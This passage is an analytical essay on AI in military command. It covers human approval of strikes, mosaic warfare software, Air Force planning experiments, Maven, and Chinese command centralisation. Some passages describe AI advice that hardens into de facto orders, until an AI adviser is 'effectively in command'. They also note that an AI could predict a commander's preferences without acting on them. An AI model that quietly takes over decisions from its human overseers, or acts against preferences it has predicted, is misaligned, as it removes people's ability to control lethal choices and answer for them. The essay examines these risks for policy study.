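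Perfect prediction wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose the AI knows that striking now will kill all four people and that waiting will let the radar escape. The strike is then justified only if V is more than 4, and someone still has to decide whether it is. Most officers would refuse to say how many lives the radar is worth, and the law of war doesn't specify a number. But each time they approve or reject a strike like this, they imply something about that number.

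But Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can sometimes specify the judgment before an attack, and that one human judgment can then govern many automated decisions. The sliding scale in the war against Islamic State came close to specifying judgment in this way. An AI could apply such a scale, probably more consistently than tired officers. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) found that in complex environments, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends a great deal on whether better prediction makes automated decisions possible. So better prediction doesn't guarantee a job for the person approving each strike. That person is most useful in cases that the people who wrote the scale didn't foresee, such as when the car is carrying someone on the way to negotiate a ceasefire.

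Strong AI weakens the argument further. Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about software that did not understand why its predictions mattered, and in 2023 Lindsay still called artificial general intelligence science fiction. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic 2026) gives an example of how newer AI can handle an order. A commander says a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent built on a language model can divide the task into smaller goals, send sensors to look, weigh conflicting reports and decide when to ask a person. Some of that is judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because the agent is deciding which risks of error are acceptable.

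Strong AI can also predict a person's judgments. After studying hundreds of a general's past decisions, it may be able to predict what the general would say about the family's car, perhaps better than the general's deputy could. Similarly, an assistant that knows you hate getting wet can tell you to take the umbrella.

But the general's past decisions may be a poor guide on the day the government changes its war aims, and the AI may not know about the change. The general must also trust the AI to act on the general's preferences, since it could predict them without following them. And even if the AI imitated the general's judgment perfectly, the general would still have to answer for the result. That responsibility remains however good the AI becomes, so it is a better reason to expect commanders to keep the decision for long than their belief that AI can't exercise judgment.

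Davidovic thinks agents of this kind make human judgment ineffective in the parts of the kill chain where they operate, and opposes using them to combine intelligence or manage battles when lives are at stake. A commander who accepts that view would have to have people do that work as well as give the final approval.

### Faults that planners know

Planners can work around a fault if they know when it occurs. Suppose an old weapon attacks the wrong object forty times in a thousand, and thirty-five of those errors happen in snow. A new weapon makes half as many errors, twenty in a thousand, but nobody has found a pattern in them. If the staff forbid the old weapon in snow, it will make far fewer errors than the new one, and the troops will have a simple rule to follow.

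Filler therefore thinks a simple, predictable system can be ethically better than an advanced one that nobody understands. But he also warns that a commander who keeps to a familiar method when a well-constrained AI would spare more civilians is accepting avoidable deaths to feel blameless.

Weapons are difficult to test realistically before a war. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme over this problem in the 1980s, arguing that no one could test the software under realistic conditions before it had to work. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Parnas described programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and computer trucks in Vietnam with debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Lindsay thinks the problem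 persists with modern AI, because wars are rare and the enemy keeps changing the conditions. The objection is weaker for a weapon that an army uses every day in a long war, because engineers then have the data and time to repair it.

Developers also update general-purpose AI models every few months, so a commander may receive a different version from the one that testers examined. War on the Rocks reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half in May 2025. The office then dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and it hasn't adapted its methods to these models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that the fragility of current models is most dangerous in the situations where autonomy is most useful, such as jamming. A cautious planner will want to see the weapon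 work in those situations before delegating the decision to it.

### Blame, credit and the idea of command

Investigators can easily identify the officer who switched on a machine that attacked the wrong target, but an officer whose machine works well shares the credit with the manufacturer, the programme office and the intelligence staff. This can lead a self-interested officer to reject the machine even when it is the safer option.

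An officer may reject a machine that makes fewer errors than people do if its errors are more likely to end the officer's career. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attack the wrong target in 2 percent of strikes and the machine does so in 1 percent. Investigators end the officer's career after one in ten of the human errors, because they accept that war is confusing, but after three in ten of the machine's errors, because the officer chose to rely on it. The risk to the officer's career is then 0.2 percent per strike with people and 0.3 percent with the machine, so the officer leaves the machine off even though it would halve the number of wrong strikes. Officers have grounds to fear being blamed. Filler describes how senior leaders can plead that they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes the blame down to their subordinates.

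The incentive could reverse once the machine became standard equipment. An officer who left it off and lost soldiers would have to explain that choice, while one who used it could say that everyone does. Career incentives tend to favor whatever the army considers normal, so they can delay a weapon's first uses for years and then help it spread quickly.

Officers' idea of their profession may be harder to change. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, write that "responsibility cannot be delegated to a machine". They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by making decisions, and they fear that officers who habitually defer to AI will lose it. Such an officer might be unable to take over when the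 AI failed.

Military instructors don't want officers to avoid AI, and they think an officer who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence. They teach that the ideal commander uses a great deal of machine advice but still makes the decision. Surveys are a better guide than this teaching to what most officers believe.

### After the first defeats

This caution may disappear once a war goes badly. A commander who is losing a hundred soldiers a day will tolerate a weapon with unknown faults if it might reduce the losses. A former senior US military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces get through their prepared target lists and start demanding new targets as fast as possible. People also tend to doubt tools less and rely on them more as the tools improve, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop*. Sparrow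 himself expected armies to drop human approval eventually, because the pressures that lead them to build autonomous weapons also push them to let the weapons choose targets.

Superiors can also order an officer to use a weapon the officer distrusts. Officers may refuse a clearly unlawful order, but doubts about an approved weapon will rarely make an order to use it unlawful. A written order gives the officer some protection if the weapon fails, so fear for their career is a weaker reason to refuse.

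Political leaders may want officers to be less cautious. In March 2026 Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026). A year earlier, he defended removing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force by saying there should be no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". The fear that one wrong attack could change a war restrains officers only if their leaders share it. Just Security's *Dangers of Hegseth's Warfighter Ethos*, written after a strike on an elementary school, argues that his attempts to dismantle civilian protections could make such incidents permissible, even when accidental.

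This objection is strong, but recent changes in US strike rules support only part of it. In 2025 the Trump administration let senior officers attack designated terrorist targets without White House approval, partly because commanders thought the old process was too slow (Air Force Times, *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, 2025). Bradley Bowman, a former Army officer who welcomed the change, still warned in The Spokesman-Review that battlefield errors can have major strategic effects. Both here and in the war against Islamic State, leaders who wanted faster decisions gave the authority to other people.

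An army can give many more people the authority to approve strikes before it needs a machine to decide. It can let colonels, and then captains, approve strikes that once needed a general, and it can train more people to approve them. This should preserve human decisions longest for planned strikes near civilians, where there is usually time to ask someone. It will help least at the front, where a sergeant may already have only seconds to approve an attack. If the army still can't keep up there, it must either organise its people and drones better or let the machines decide.

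## The case for a central AI that coordinates while people decide

An army could use AI to organise its people and drones better, while a person still decides whom to attack. The AI would choose which drone watches which road, which battery gets the next load of shells and who relays whose radio messages.

Using AI to coordinate while people decide speeds up planning, the slowest part of an attack. A staff might spend nineteen minutes working out how to hit a target and one minute getting approval. If AI cuts the planning to a minute, the whole process takes two minutes instead of twenty. Removing the approval as well saves only one more minute. Machine errors also do less harm when people make the lethal decisions. If the AI sends a drone to film the wrong field, the army loses some flying time, but no civilians are killed.

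A coordinating AI also suits how headquarters already work. Staff officers prepare options for someone else to approve, and an AI that does the same needs no new authority over weapons.

### Human command and machine control

Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) gave the clearest early statement of the idea in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the study and had been promoting the concept since 2017.

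The US military buys small numbers of expensive ships, aircraft and formations, each with its own sensors, weapons and commanders. These large units are easy to find and too valuable to risk. Clark and colleagues would replace some of them with many cheaper parts. For example, a frigate and several unmanned boats might do the work of three destroyers. Like the tiles of a mosaic, the parts can combine in many ways, so an enemy who spots them can't easily tell what they are about to do.

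The commander's own staff can't easily keep track of them either, and a junior officer cut off from headquarters has no staff. The study proposes human command with machine control, in which people set the aims and tasks, and software works out which units should do what.

A brigade commander might want to know before dawn whether the enemy is moving rocket launchers through a valley. A drone films two vehicles under netting, a satellite picks up two warm engines, and a patrol hears something heavy on the road. Software that merges these reports has to work out whether they describe two vehicles or five. If it counts too many, the commander sends forces after launchers that don't exist.

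Merging information also means leaving some of it out. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes using AI to condense reports as they go up the chain of command and distil guidance as it comes down. This would keep commanders from being overwhelmed by data, but they wouldn't know to ask about a report the software had dropped.

Next, the commander types in the tasks, with their priority, timing and acceptable risk, and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software lists the units it can reach, and the commander chooses which it may use. The software then runs something like an auction, in which each unit "bids" for tasks by reporting where it is, what it carries and how well it could do the job. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app, which picks a driver who is nearby and has a suitable car.

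The software simulates combinations of units and tactics and offers the commander a few complete plans. If none is good enough, the commander changes the tasks and runs the simulation again. Once the commander picks a plan, the staff send the orders, though the software could take over that job later if people come to trust it. Units report back when they finish a task, can't finish it, or meet something the commander asked to hear about, such as an unexpected enemy force. The software uses those reports to update its picture of the situation, and the cycle starts again.

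A commander in this system approves plans, and one plan may contain a dozen tasks. According to the study, units would "operate autonomously once tasked". If one of those tasks is to destroy any launchers in the valley, the commander has only set limits, and the machines will choose the targets.

So human command, in the study's sense, doesn't guarantee that a person decides whom to attack. An army that wants this guarantee has to add a rule requiring the software to send a person a separate request for each attack, identifying the target. The software may still tell drones to move, watch, relay or wait without such a request.

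Strong AI makes such a rule more important. Clark and colleagues were writing about narrow software, which they contrasted with an imaginary general AI that would decide what needed doing, write its own orders and approve its own plan. Nobody could build that in 2020, so people had to stay in command. Strong AI could do much of it, so people would stay in command only if the army chose to keep them there.

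### Matching drones to tasks

Mathematicians call the matching step an assignment problem. Suppose the brigade has three drones and three areas to observe. The table gives the flight times in minutes.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Drone C | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Let c(i,j) be the cost of sending drone i to area j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if drone i goes there and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to minimise the sum of c(i,j) × x(i,j) over all pairs, with exactly one area for each drone and exactly one drone for each area.

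The obvious method is to let each drone in turn take its nearest free area. A takes area 1 (2 minutes away), B takes area 2 (8 minutes) and C is left with area 3 (10 minutes), for a total of 20 minutes. The best plan sends A to area 2 (3 minutes), B to area 1 (3 minutes) and C to area 3 (10 minutes). This cuts the total to 16 minutes because A flies one minute longer but B flies five minutes less.

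The reason to send A to area 2 is in B's row, not A's, so whoever makes the plan needs to see both. This is why a view of the whole force helps even when each drone makes a sensible choice by itself. The result of the nearest-area method also depends on the order in which the drones choose. If C chooses first, then B, then A, the total is 25 minutes, the worst of the six possible plans.

Three drones can be matched to three areas in six ways, but ten drones can be matched to ten areas in more than three million. In 1955 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published an efficient method that finds the best match without trying them all, and a laptop can now match a thousand drones to a thousand areas in about a second. This step therefore doesn't need strong AI. It is harder to decide what to put in the table and what to minimise.

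The 16-minute plan minimises total flying time, but C doesn't arrive until 10 minutes have passed. If the commander wants all three areas under observation as soon as possible, it may be better to send A to area 3, B to area 1 and C to area 2. The last drones then arrive after 9 minutes, although total flying time rises to 21. The minute saved may make no difference, or it may let the drones spot the launchers before they drive away. Software can find the best plan for either goal, but somebody has to choose the goal first.

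The table also leaves out danger. Suppose there is an anti-aircraft gun in area 2, and A carries the brigade's only good night camera. The commander can add a penalty, in minutes, to A's flight time to area 2. If the penalty is more than four minutes, the 20-minute plan becomes the best one. To choose the penalty, the commander has to decide how much the camera is worth, which can't be calculated from flight times.

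A simple table also treats each pairing as separate, but in real tasks the pairings often depend on each other. A drone behind a hill may be useless unless another drone relays its video. Captain Steven Mohan, an air battle manager (someone who directs aircraft and matches them to targets), described a harder case in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He may need one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link to connect them. The value of each depends on the others, so the planner has to compare whole packages.

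The numbers may also be wrong. Suppose B's last position report is old, and B is 12 minutes from area 1, not 3. The "best" plan then takes 25 minutes, while the naive plan still takes 20. An enemy can cause such errors with decoys or false signals. Clark and colleagues think software can gain an advantage over the enemy by proposing plans a human staff would never consider. Some might look less likely to succeed on paper but work better because the enemy doesn't expect them.

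Strong AI could help most with the table that Kuhn's method works from. Unlike that method, it could notice that a drone behind a hill needs a relay, or ask the commander whether total flying time is what matters.

### The mosaic wargames

Clark and colleagues ran three wargames set around 2035. The scenarios were an evacuation from the Democratic Republic of Congo, a war against a regional power, and an attack on a network of missiles and radars in Tanzania and Kenya. In each game, a traditional team used the forces the Pentagon already intended to buy and planned operations much as staffs do today. A mosaic team had forces of roughly equal strength, but with many more small and unmanned units, and used a simplified version of the control software.

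The third was the hardest. Both teams wanted to attack throughout the western Indian Ocean at the same time, so that the enemy couldn't keep up, but only the mosaic team managed it. Although it lost more units than the traditional team, its losses cost less than a third as much. The traditional team spent so long planning its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth. The mosaic team planned faster because its software produced what players considered "85 percent solutions", which they only had to adjust.

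This is weaker evidence for the software than it looks, because the mosaic team had different forces and more people as well as different planning tools, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The traditional team also narrowed the gap in the third game, mainly through ordinary mission command, giving its subordinate units more freedom and planning their tactics in less detail.

The organisers scripted the enemy's moves and sometimes adjusted the script. Without a live opponent trying to outwit either team, they couldn't test the claim that mosaic forces would overwhelm enemy commanders. They included jamming, but assumed that units could exchange messages through their neighbours and that each force could reach its commander from time to time.

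Players accepted most of the software's plans quickly, which Clark and colleagues count as a sign that commanders can come to trust such a system. But they admit that players didn't question or analyse the plans much. The software had only crude descriptions of the units, so there wasn't much to analyse. Players also relied on a single score attached to each plan, although it didn't truly measure what the force could do.

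In the games, a player who disliked all the software's plans could change the tasks and run it again, but couldn't assemble a different plan by hand. The organisers wanted to stop players from falling back on old habits. In a war, the same rule would limit the commander to plans the software had produced. An officer who is supposed to be in command should at least be able to order a different one.

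### The Air Force's experiments

Since then, armed forces have tried real software on parts of this cycle. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, programmers worked alongside battle managers for two weeks to build AI tools and test them in simulated battles.

The first experiment took place in April with American and Canadian personnel, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). It tested whether a staff does better with AI than without it. The staff worked through one scenario as usual, then a similar one with AI. With AI they made decisions seven times faster, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The Air Force told Breaking Defense that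 the machines made errors at about the same rate as people (*AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*). But the staff used the AI second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The second experiment, in July, covered a single task, choosing the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 options per problem, with three minutes to consider them. No officer can compare 300 options in three minutes, so in practice they look at whatever the software ranks near the top.

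Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put it at about 400 times, using figures from Major General Robert Claude, who said the AI wrote ten plans in eight seconds while a human staff wrote three in sixteen minutes. The larger number is a ratio of plans per second, which isn't very useful because a commander usually needs one good plan.

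Accounts of the errors differ as well. Officially, the software was about as accurate as people. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent. Claude said some of the AI's plans weren't viable and the faults were subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather. Mohan saw tools give inaccurate results and fail to recognise messages. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* concluded that the algorithms still need close supervision.

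Subtle faults are a particular problem when an AI writes the plan and an officer decides whether to approve it. Anybody can reject a plan that sends tanks to fight aircraft. But to notice that a plan relies on a sensor that won't work through cloud, the officer needs to know as much as the person who would otherwise have written the plan, and must find the fault in a fraction of the time.

The third experiment, in September, added British personnel. Teams had to write whole plans, for instance to protect a disabled Navy ship or move aircraft whose base had been damaged. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically sound. The machines took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 percent.

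These figures compare machines' plans with people's plans. They don't show how well people and machines plan together, which is how the Air Force means to use the tools. A human reviewer might catch the 3 percent of plans that fail, or might reject some good ones because they look odd. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some of the AI's plans as 80 percent solutions and a good foundation to work from.

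Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand, and people forgot some of it under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written briefings into a form its software could use, which gave it tidier data than a wartime headquarters would usually have.

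The experiment used unclassified substitutes for real weapons data, and organisers added the effects of weather by hand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing these plans is only one of thirteen steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97 percent of the time, and if its errors were independent and nobody caught them, about a third of the finished plans would contain an error.

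In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools, which identified objects, matched forces to them and wrote plans. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now do five or six in that time (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). That is one officer's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing its data. Ohlund pointed out that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack, but must prepare options for the general who can. He wants computers to prepare those options.

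In the next DASH, in July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools freed the operators' attention, but gives no figures for speed or errors. None of the Air Force's accounts describes an opponent who jammed the links or fed the tools false reports.

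Despite these faults, the tools that programmers built in two weeks saved a great deal of time and made about as many mistakes as people. A finished product should do better. That strengthens the case for coordination, but it also changes the calculation at the start of this section. Nobody worries about one minute of approval after nineteen minutes of planning, but once planning takes only one minute, approval is half the total, and an officer looking to save more time will notice it.

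### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army has longer experience with a coordinating system, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which began as a program for studying drone footage. The system gathers data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets, shows where friendly forces are and sends each strike request up the chain of command for approval. The 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

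For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed people who worked on the system and watched one of the exercises. She reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the US targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history.

Most of the labour saved was clerical. Without Maven, soldiers collect the images, process them, look for a suitable weapon and ask for permission largely by hand, and they can make mistakes at each stage. Soldiers who use it still choose the targets and approve the strikes. If the figures are roughly right, an army can save a great deal of labour without delegating any lethal decisions.

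The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because nobody had 20 people run the same exercise without Maven. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets, and satellites, networks and weapons had improved for two decades. The figure of 20 people also counts only the targeting cell, not the programmers at the 21 or more companies that worked on the system. Still, the reduction was a hundredfold, so if better satellites and everything else explain a tenfold saving, Maven explains another tenfold.

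The exercises also lacked an enemy trying to spoil the data. Soldiers once noticed that changing weather had made a recognition algorithm less accurate, and the developers were able to improve it. An opponent who studies the algorithm and builds decoys to fool it is a harder problem than bad weather. US forces have since used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* That shows Maven can work at scale in combat, but it doesn't show how many strikes hit the right target.

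Maven's spread is probably better evidence of what commanders want than any of the experiments. Its first test with the corps, in August 2020, didn't go especially well. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) reports that Maven was central to the corps' targeting by 2022, had 20,000 active users by 2025, and was licensed to every US combatant command by early 2026. Armed forces rarely adopt anything that fast, and the US military did so while insisting that people still decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A later commander could drop that promise, but Cooper saw no conflict between it and his praise for AI that turns days of work into seconds.

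Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want similar systems used for more than the Army's targeting. One of their two cases is supplying artillery with ammunition, which involves no lethal decision. An artillery unit that finds targets faster also runs out of shells faster, so resupply has to speed up too. The other case is planning air operations, which includes choosing targets and weapons and starts 72 hours ahead. AI might shorten that considerably and let aircraft respond to events on the day they happen.

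They think the software is the easier part. Much of the data it needs is in slides and home-made spreadsheets kept by individual units. A central AI can't send shells from a depot that is missing from its data, and if a spreadsheet is a week out of date, the AI will plan to use shells that have already been fired. Fixing this is bureaucratic work, and it may delay central coordination longer than any limit on the AI's intelligence.

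### Agent Network and the orchestrator

The Pentagon has ordered work on both problems. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 gave the department's digital and AI office new authority to open up the data. It also launched Agent Network, one of seven projects intended to set the pace for the whole department. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to executing the kill chain.

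That covers every step in the mosaic cycle, and more than Maven did for the 18th Airborne Corps. An agent could detect a gap in the picture, send a drone to fill it and revise the plan before anyone asks. The project's brief description doesn't specify which steps need a person's approval. "Decision support" suggests that people will make the final choice, but executing the kill chain includes the attack itself. Agent Network could become either the kind of coordinating AI Clark and colleagues had in mind or a way to delegate lethal decisions.

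The second project concerns drones directly. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a prize contest worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator". This is software that lets a commander direct many unmanned vehicles in plain language, by stating the result they want and any limits, instead of steering each machine or clicking through menus. (The Air Force uses the same word for a different program, which connects planning tools from competing companies in the DASH experiments and doesn't control drones.)

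Plain-language orders would make a system like the one in the mosaic wargames much less work to use. An officer could say, "Watch the three river crossings until dawn and stay away from the town," and the software would work out the flight times, relays and battery changes. Officers already give orders this way, so they would need little training.

It also makes orders easier to misunderstand. "Keep the road clear" might mean watching it, blocking it or attacking anything that drives onto it. A good lieutenant would infer the meaning from the situation or ask, and a strong AI might do the same. If the orchestrator must ask a person to approve each attack, a wrong guess will usually waste only some flying time, because the commander will see the strange request and can refuse it. Without that rule, the commander may not discover the misunderstanding until after the attack.

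## The case that a central AI would come to command people

A central coordinating AI would send tasks to soldiers as well as drones, and a soldier who received a strange task would have to decide whether to carry it out. Sparrow and Henschke expect soldiers to get into the habit of obeying. Scharre described teams of people and machines as centaurs, which have a human head and torso on a horse's body, because a person leads and the machines supply speed, sensors and strength. Sparrow and Henschke think many teams will instead be minotaurs, which have a bull's head on a human body. In those teams, the AI would choose targets and set goals, and people would do the physical work.

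### How advice becomes an order

The argument starts from the physical limits of robots, which in 2023 still struggled with mud and with jobs that need dexterous hands. Armies therefore needed people to load ammunition, build defences and clear houses. An army that automates whatever it can will automate much of the thinking before the physical work, so its gun crews will haul and load the shells while a computer picks the target.

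Software already directs the workers in Amazon's warehouses. It decides which goods to ship, and handheld devices show workers what to collect and where. The software also stores goods wherever that will save time instead of in fixed places, so the workers couldn't find anything without it. They obey because they have no other way to do the job. Soldiers could end up in the same position if their army let AI distribute its ammunition and drones.

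Ignoring the device's good advice wastes a few minutes in a warehouse but may get people killed in combat. Sparrow and Henschke's military example is the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset the US Army wanted to use to show soldiers tactical data as they move. In 2022 the Army asked companies about adding software that would detect targets, predict tactics and serve as a "digital battlefield assistant".

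Suppose a corporal is about to lead a few soldiers down an alley that looks empty, and the AI recommends the next street instead through the corporal's headset. The AI has video from two drones and several other soldiers' helmets, while the corporal can see only the alley. If the corporal takes the alley anyway and meets a machine gun, someone will ask why they ignored the warning. People also tend to defer to a machine that has usually been right, so after enough of these warnings the corporal stops questioning them. The AI's advice then has the force of an order, even though nobody has given the AI formal authority.

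This is convincing when the AI has information the soldier lacks, such as the position of the machine gun, but less so when the soldier can see something the AI has missed, such as a white cloth in a window.

Officers could come to defer in the same way. In an essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, an imagined AI adviser called "Niner+" has trained for years beside the commander of a battlegroup, a force of roughly 600 to 1,200 troops. The commander has known the battlegroup's intelligence officer, a young captain, for only weeks or months. When the captain and the AI disagree about the enemy's plans, the commander will probably side with the AI, and the human staff will gradually lose their influence. If the commander then dies in battle, the successor inherits an adviser with years of training for the job, and if the successor defers to it by instinct, the AI is effectively in command.

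### Scharre's reply

Scharre and Sparrow debated the minotaur idea in *AI* (2023), a US Army War College podcast. Scharre took it seriously as a warning, but he stressed that people choose how to use a technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently. He thinks people should keep some tasks even if machines would do them better, and he calls decisions about using force the essence of the military profession.

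Scharre also thought armed forces were moving slowly. AI took up about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget at the time, although a former defence secretary had called it his top priority. Professional identity can also slow adoption, as when sailors resisted steam power partly because they saw their job as working the rigging, not turning wrenches in an engine room. Officers may also dislike orders they can't understand. AI programs have found moves in chess and Go whose value becomes clear only much later in the game. Scharre thought armed forces might welcome a machine that reacts faster but hesitate over one that does something "spooky and weird".

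Chess is an awkward example for Scharre, though. The idea of centaur warfare comes from a period when teams of people and chess programs beat either playing alone. As he acknowledged, the programs are now so good that a human partner only hinders them. War is much messier than chess, so people may remain useful for longer. But if they eventually stop improving the results, the case for centaurs will depend on his view that people should make some decisions regardless.

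Armed forces have also sped up since the debate, as Maven's spread shows. Sparrow and Henschke predicted that AI would soon be good at the thinking parts of war, and the Air Force's planning experiments suggest they were right.

The claim about robots needs more qualification. Amazon had deployed a million warehouse robots by mid-2025, although people still handle many of the awkward items. In Ukraine, both sides use ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position north of Kharkiv with drones and ground robots and no infantry. But people steer most of these robots, and armies still rely on infantry to hold trenches and clear buildings. Flying drones avoid the mud and now do much of the killing.

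So robots became useful in ground combat before they could operate without people. A soldier who drives one from a bunker is like a centaur, with a human head and a machine body, but an AI can still tell that soldier where to drive. Better robots therefore reduce the number of people on the front line, but they don't determine whether people or AI will lead.

Armies may struggle to recruit people for minotaur teams. Sparrow asked Scharre why anyone would join up to be "fodder for the machines". Civilians may object too. In a later podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Sparrow imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint why they are there and hearing "A computer told me to be here". He doubts this answer would win over the people of an occupied territory. Henschke suggests training soldiers to question an AI's commands, much as armies learned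 to train them in the law of war. An army could also have officers issue the AI's orders as their own, but that would only hide the problem.

A general who adopts such a system doesn't have to take orders from it. Sparrow and Henschke accept that the same team can look like a minotaur if you consider only the squad, and like a centaur if you include the officer who sets the AI's goals. The professional pride that Scharre describes would therefore make junior and middle-ranking officers resist the most, because they would lose the most authority, but they would also have the least say over what the army buys.

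### Orders that bypass junior officers

Armies have many layers of command partly because a commander can follow only a few things at once. A brigade of 4,000 soldiers might contain 400 squads. No general can read 400 reports and write 400 orders, so the headquarters in between do most of that work. With a central AI, the general could state the aim, and the AI could send each squad leader a task without involving a colonel or a captain.

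Captains would lose discretion as well as paperwork. Under mission command, they have that discretion largely because they know the local situation better than the general does. That reason becomes weaker if the general can watch the captain's video along with everyone else's. Matei and Reed warn that such visibility can tempt senior leaders to closely supervise every tactical decision.

They still favour AI because it can help junior officers too. They imagine a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut whose uncluttered display shows one important alert, a suspected armoured column three kilometres away. He requests a strike while analysts at headquarters study the wider battle. He has the information he needs without having to read everyone else's reports.

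A junior officer can act only on what the software shows him. If his superiors set it to show him every threat in his area, he has more freedom than a captain with a paper map. If they set it to show only the target they want him to attack, he has almost none. AI could therefore increase or reduce his discretion, depending on how far senior leaders trust junior officers.

Leaders who fear their officers may use an AI to send orders straight from the top to the troops. An officer with discretion can use it to disobey, and one who leads troops independently may win their personal loyalty. Sending orders through an AI reduces both risks, but it has drawbacks. A general who is choosing a route for one squad is neglecting the others, and squads that never make decisions may do badly when they lose contact with headquarters. Leaders who trust their officers therefore have good reasons to leave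 them alone.

### China's armed forces

The leaders of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have this problem of trust. Some PLA researchers want mission command because they expect future wars to demand more decisions than a few senior people can make. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), summarising *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*, their study for the research organisation RAND, say that Beijing strongly prefers central political control. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, notes that PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, and that the concentration of power in Xi Jinping's hands runs counter to it.

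China's military and political leaders already use "skip-echelon" command to bypass intermediate officers and give orders directly to lower-level PLA formations, according to Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025). Without AI, they can do this for only a few units at a time, but a central AI could let them do it for the whole force.

Xi has shown little trust in his generals. In 2022 he appointed six people to the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA, and by the end of January 2026 five of them had gone. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes the sixth as a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks Xi may be betting that AI can make up for the damage done by these departures.

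Other researchers have suggested similar motives. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) argues that if corruption persists at high rank, PLA leaders could seek AI command systems to bypass disloyal officers. In a March 2026 article that Lim discusses, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul think the leadership may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. They drew on thousands of procurement requests. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, which examines requests from 2023 and 2024, lists AI decision-support systems among the things the PLA wants.

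The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants AI to advise its officers, but weak evidence that Xi wants AI to replace them. The US military also buys decision-support systems, and people don't take this as a sign that the president distrusts his officers.

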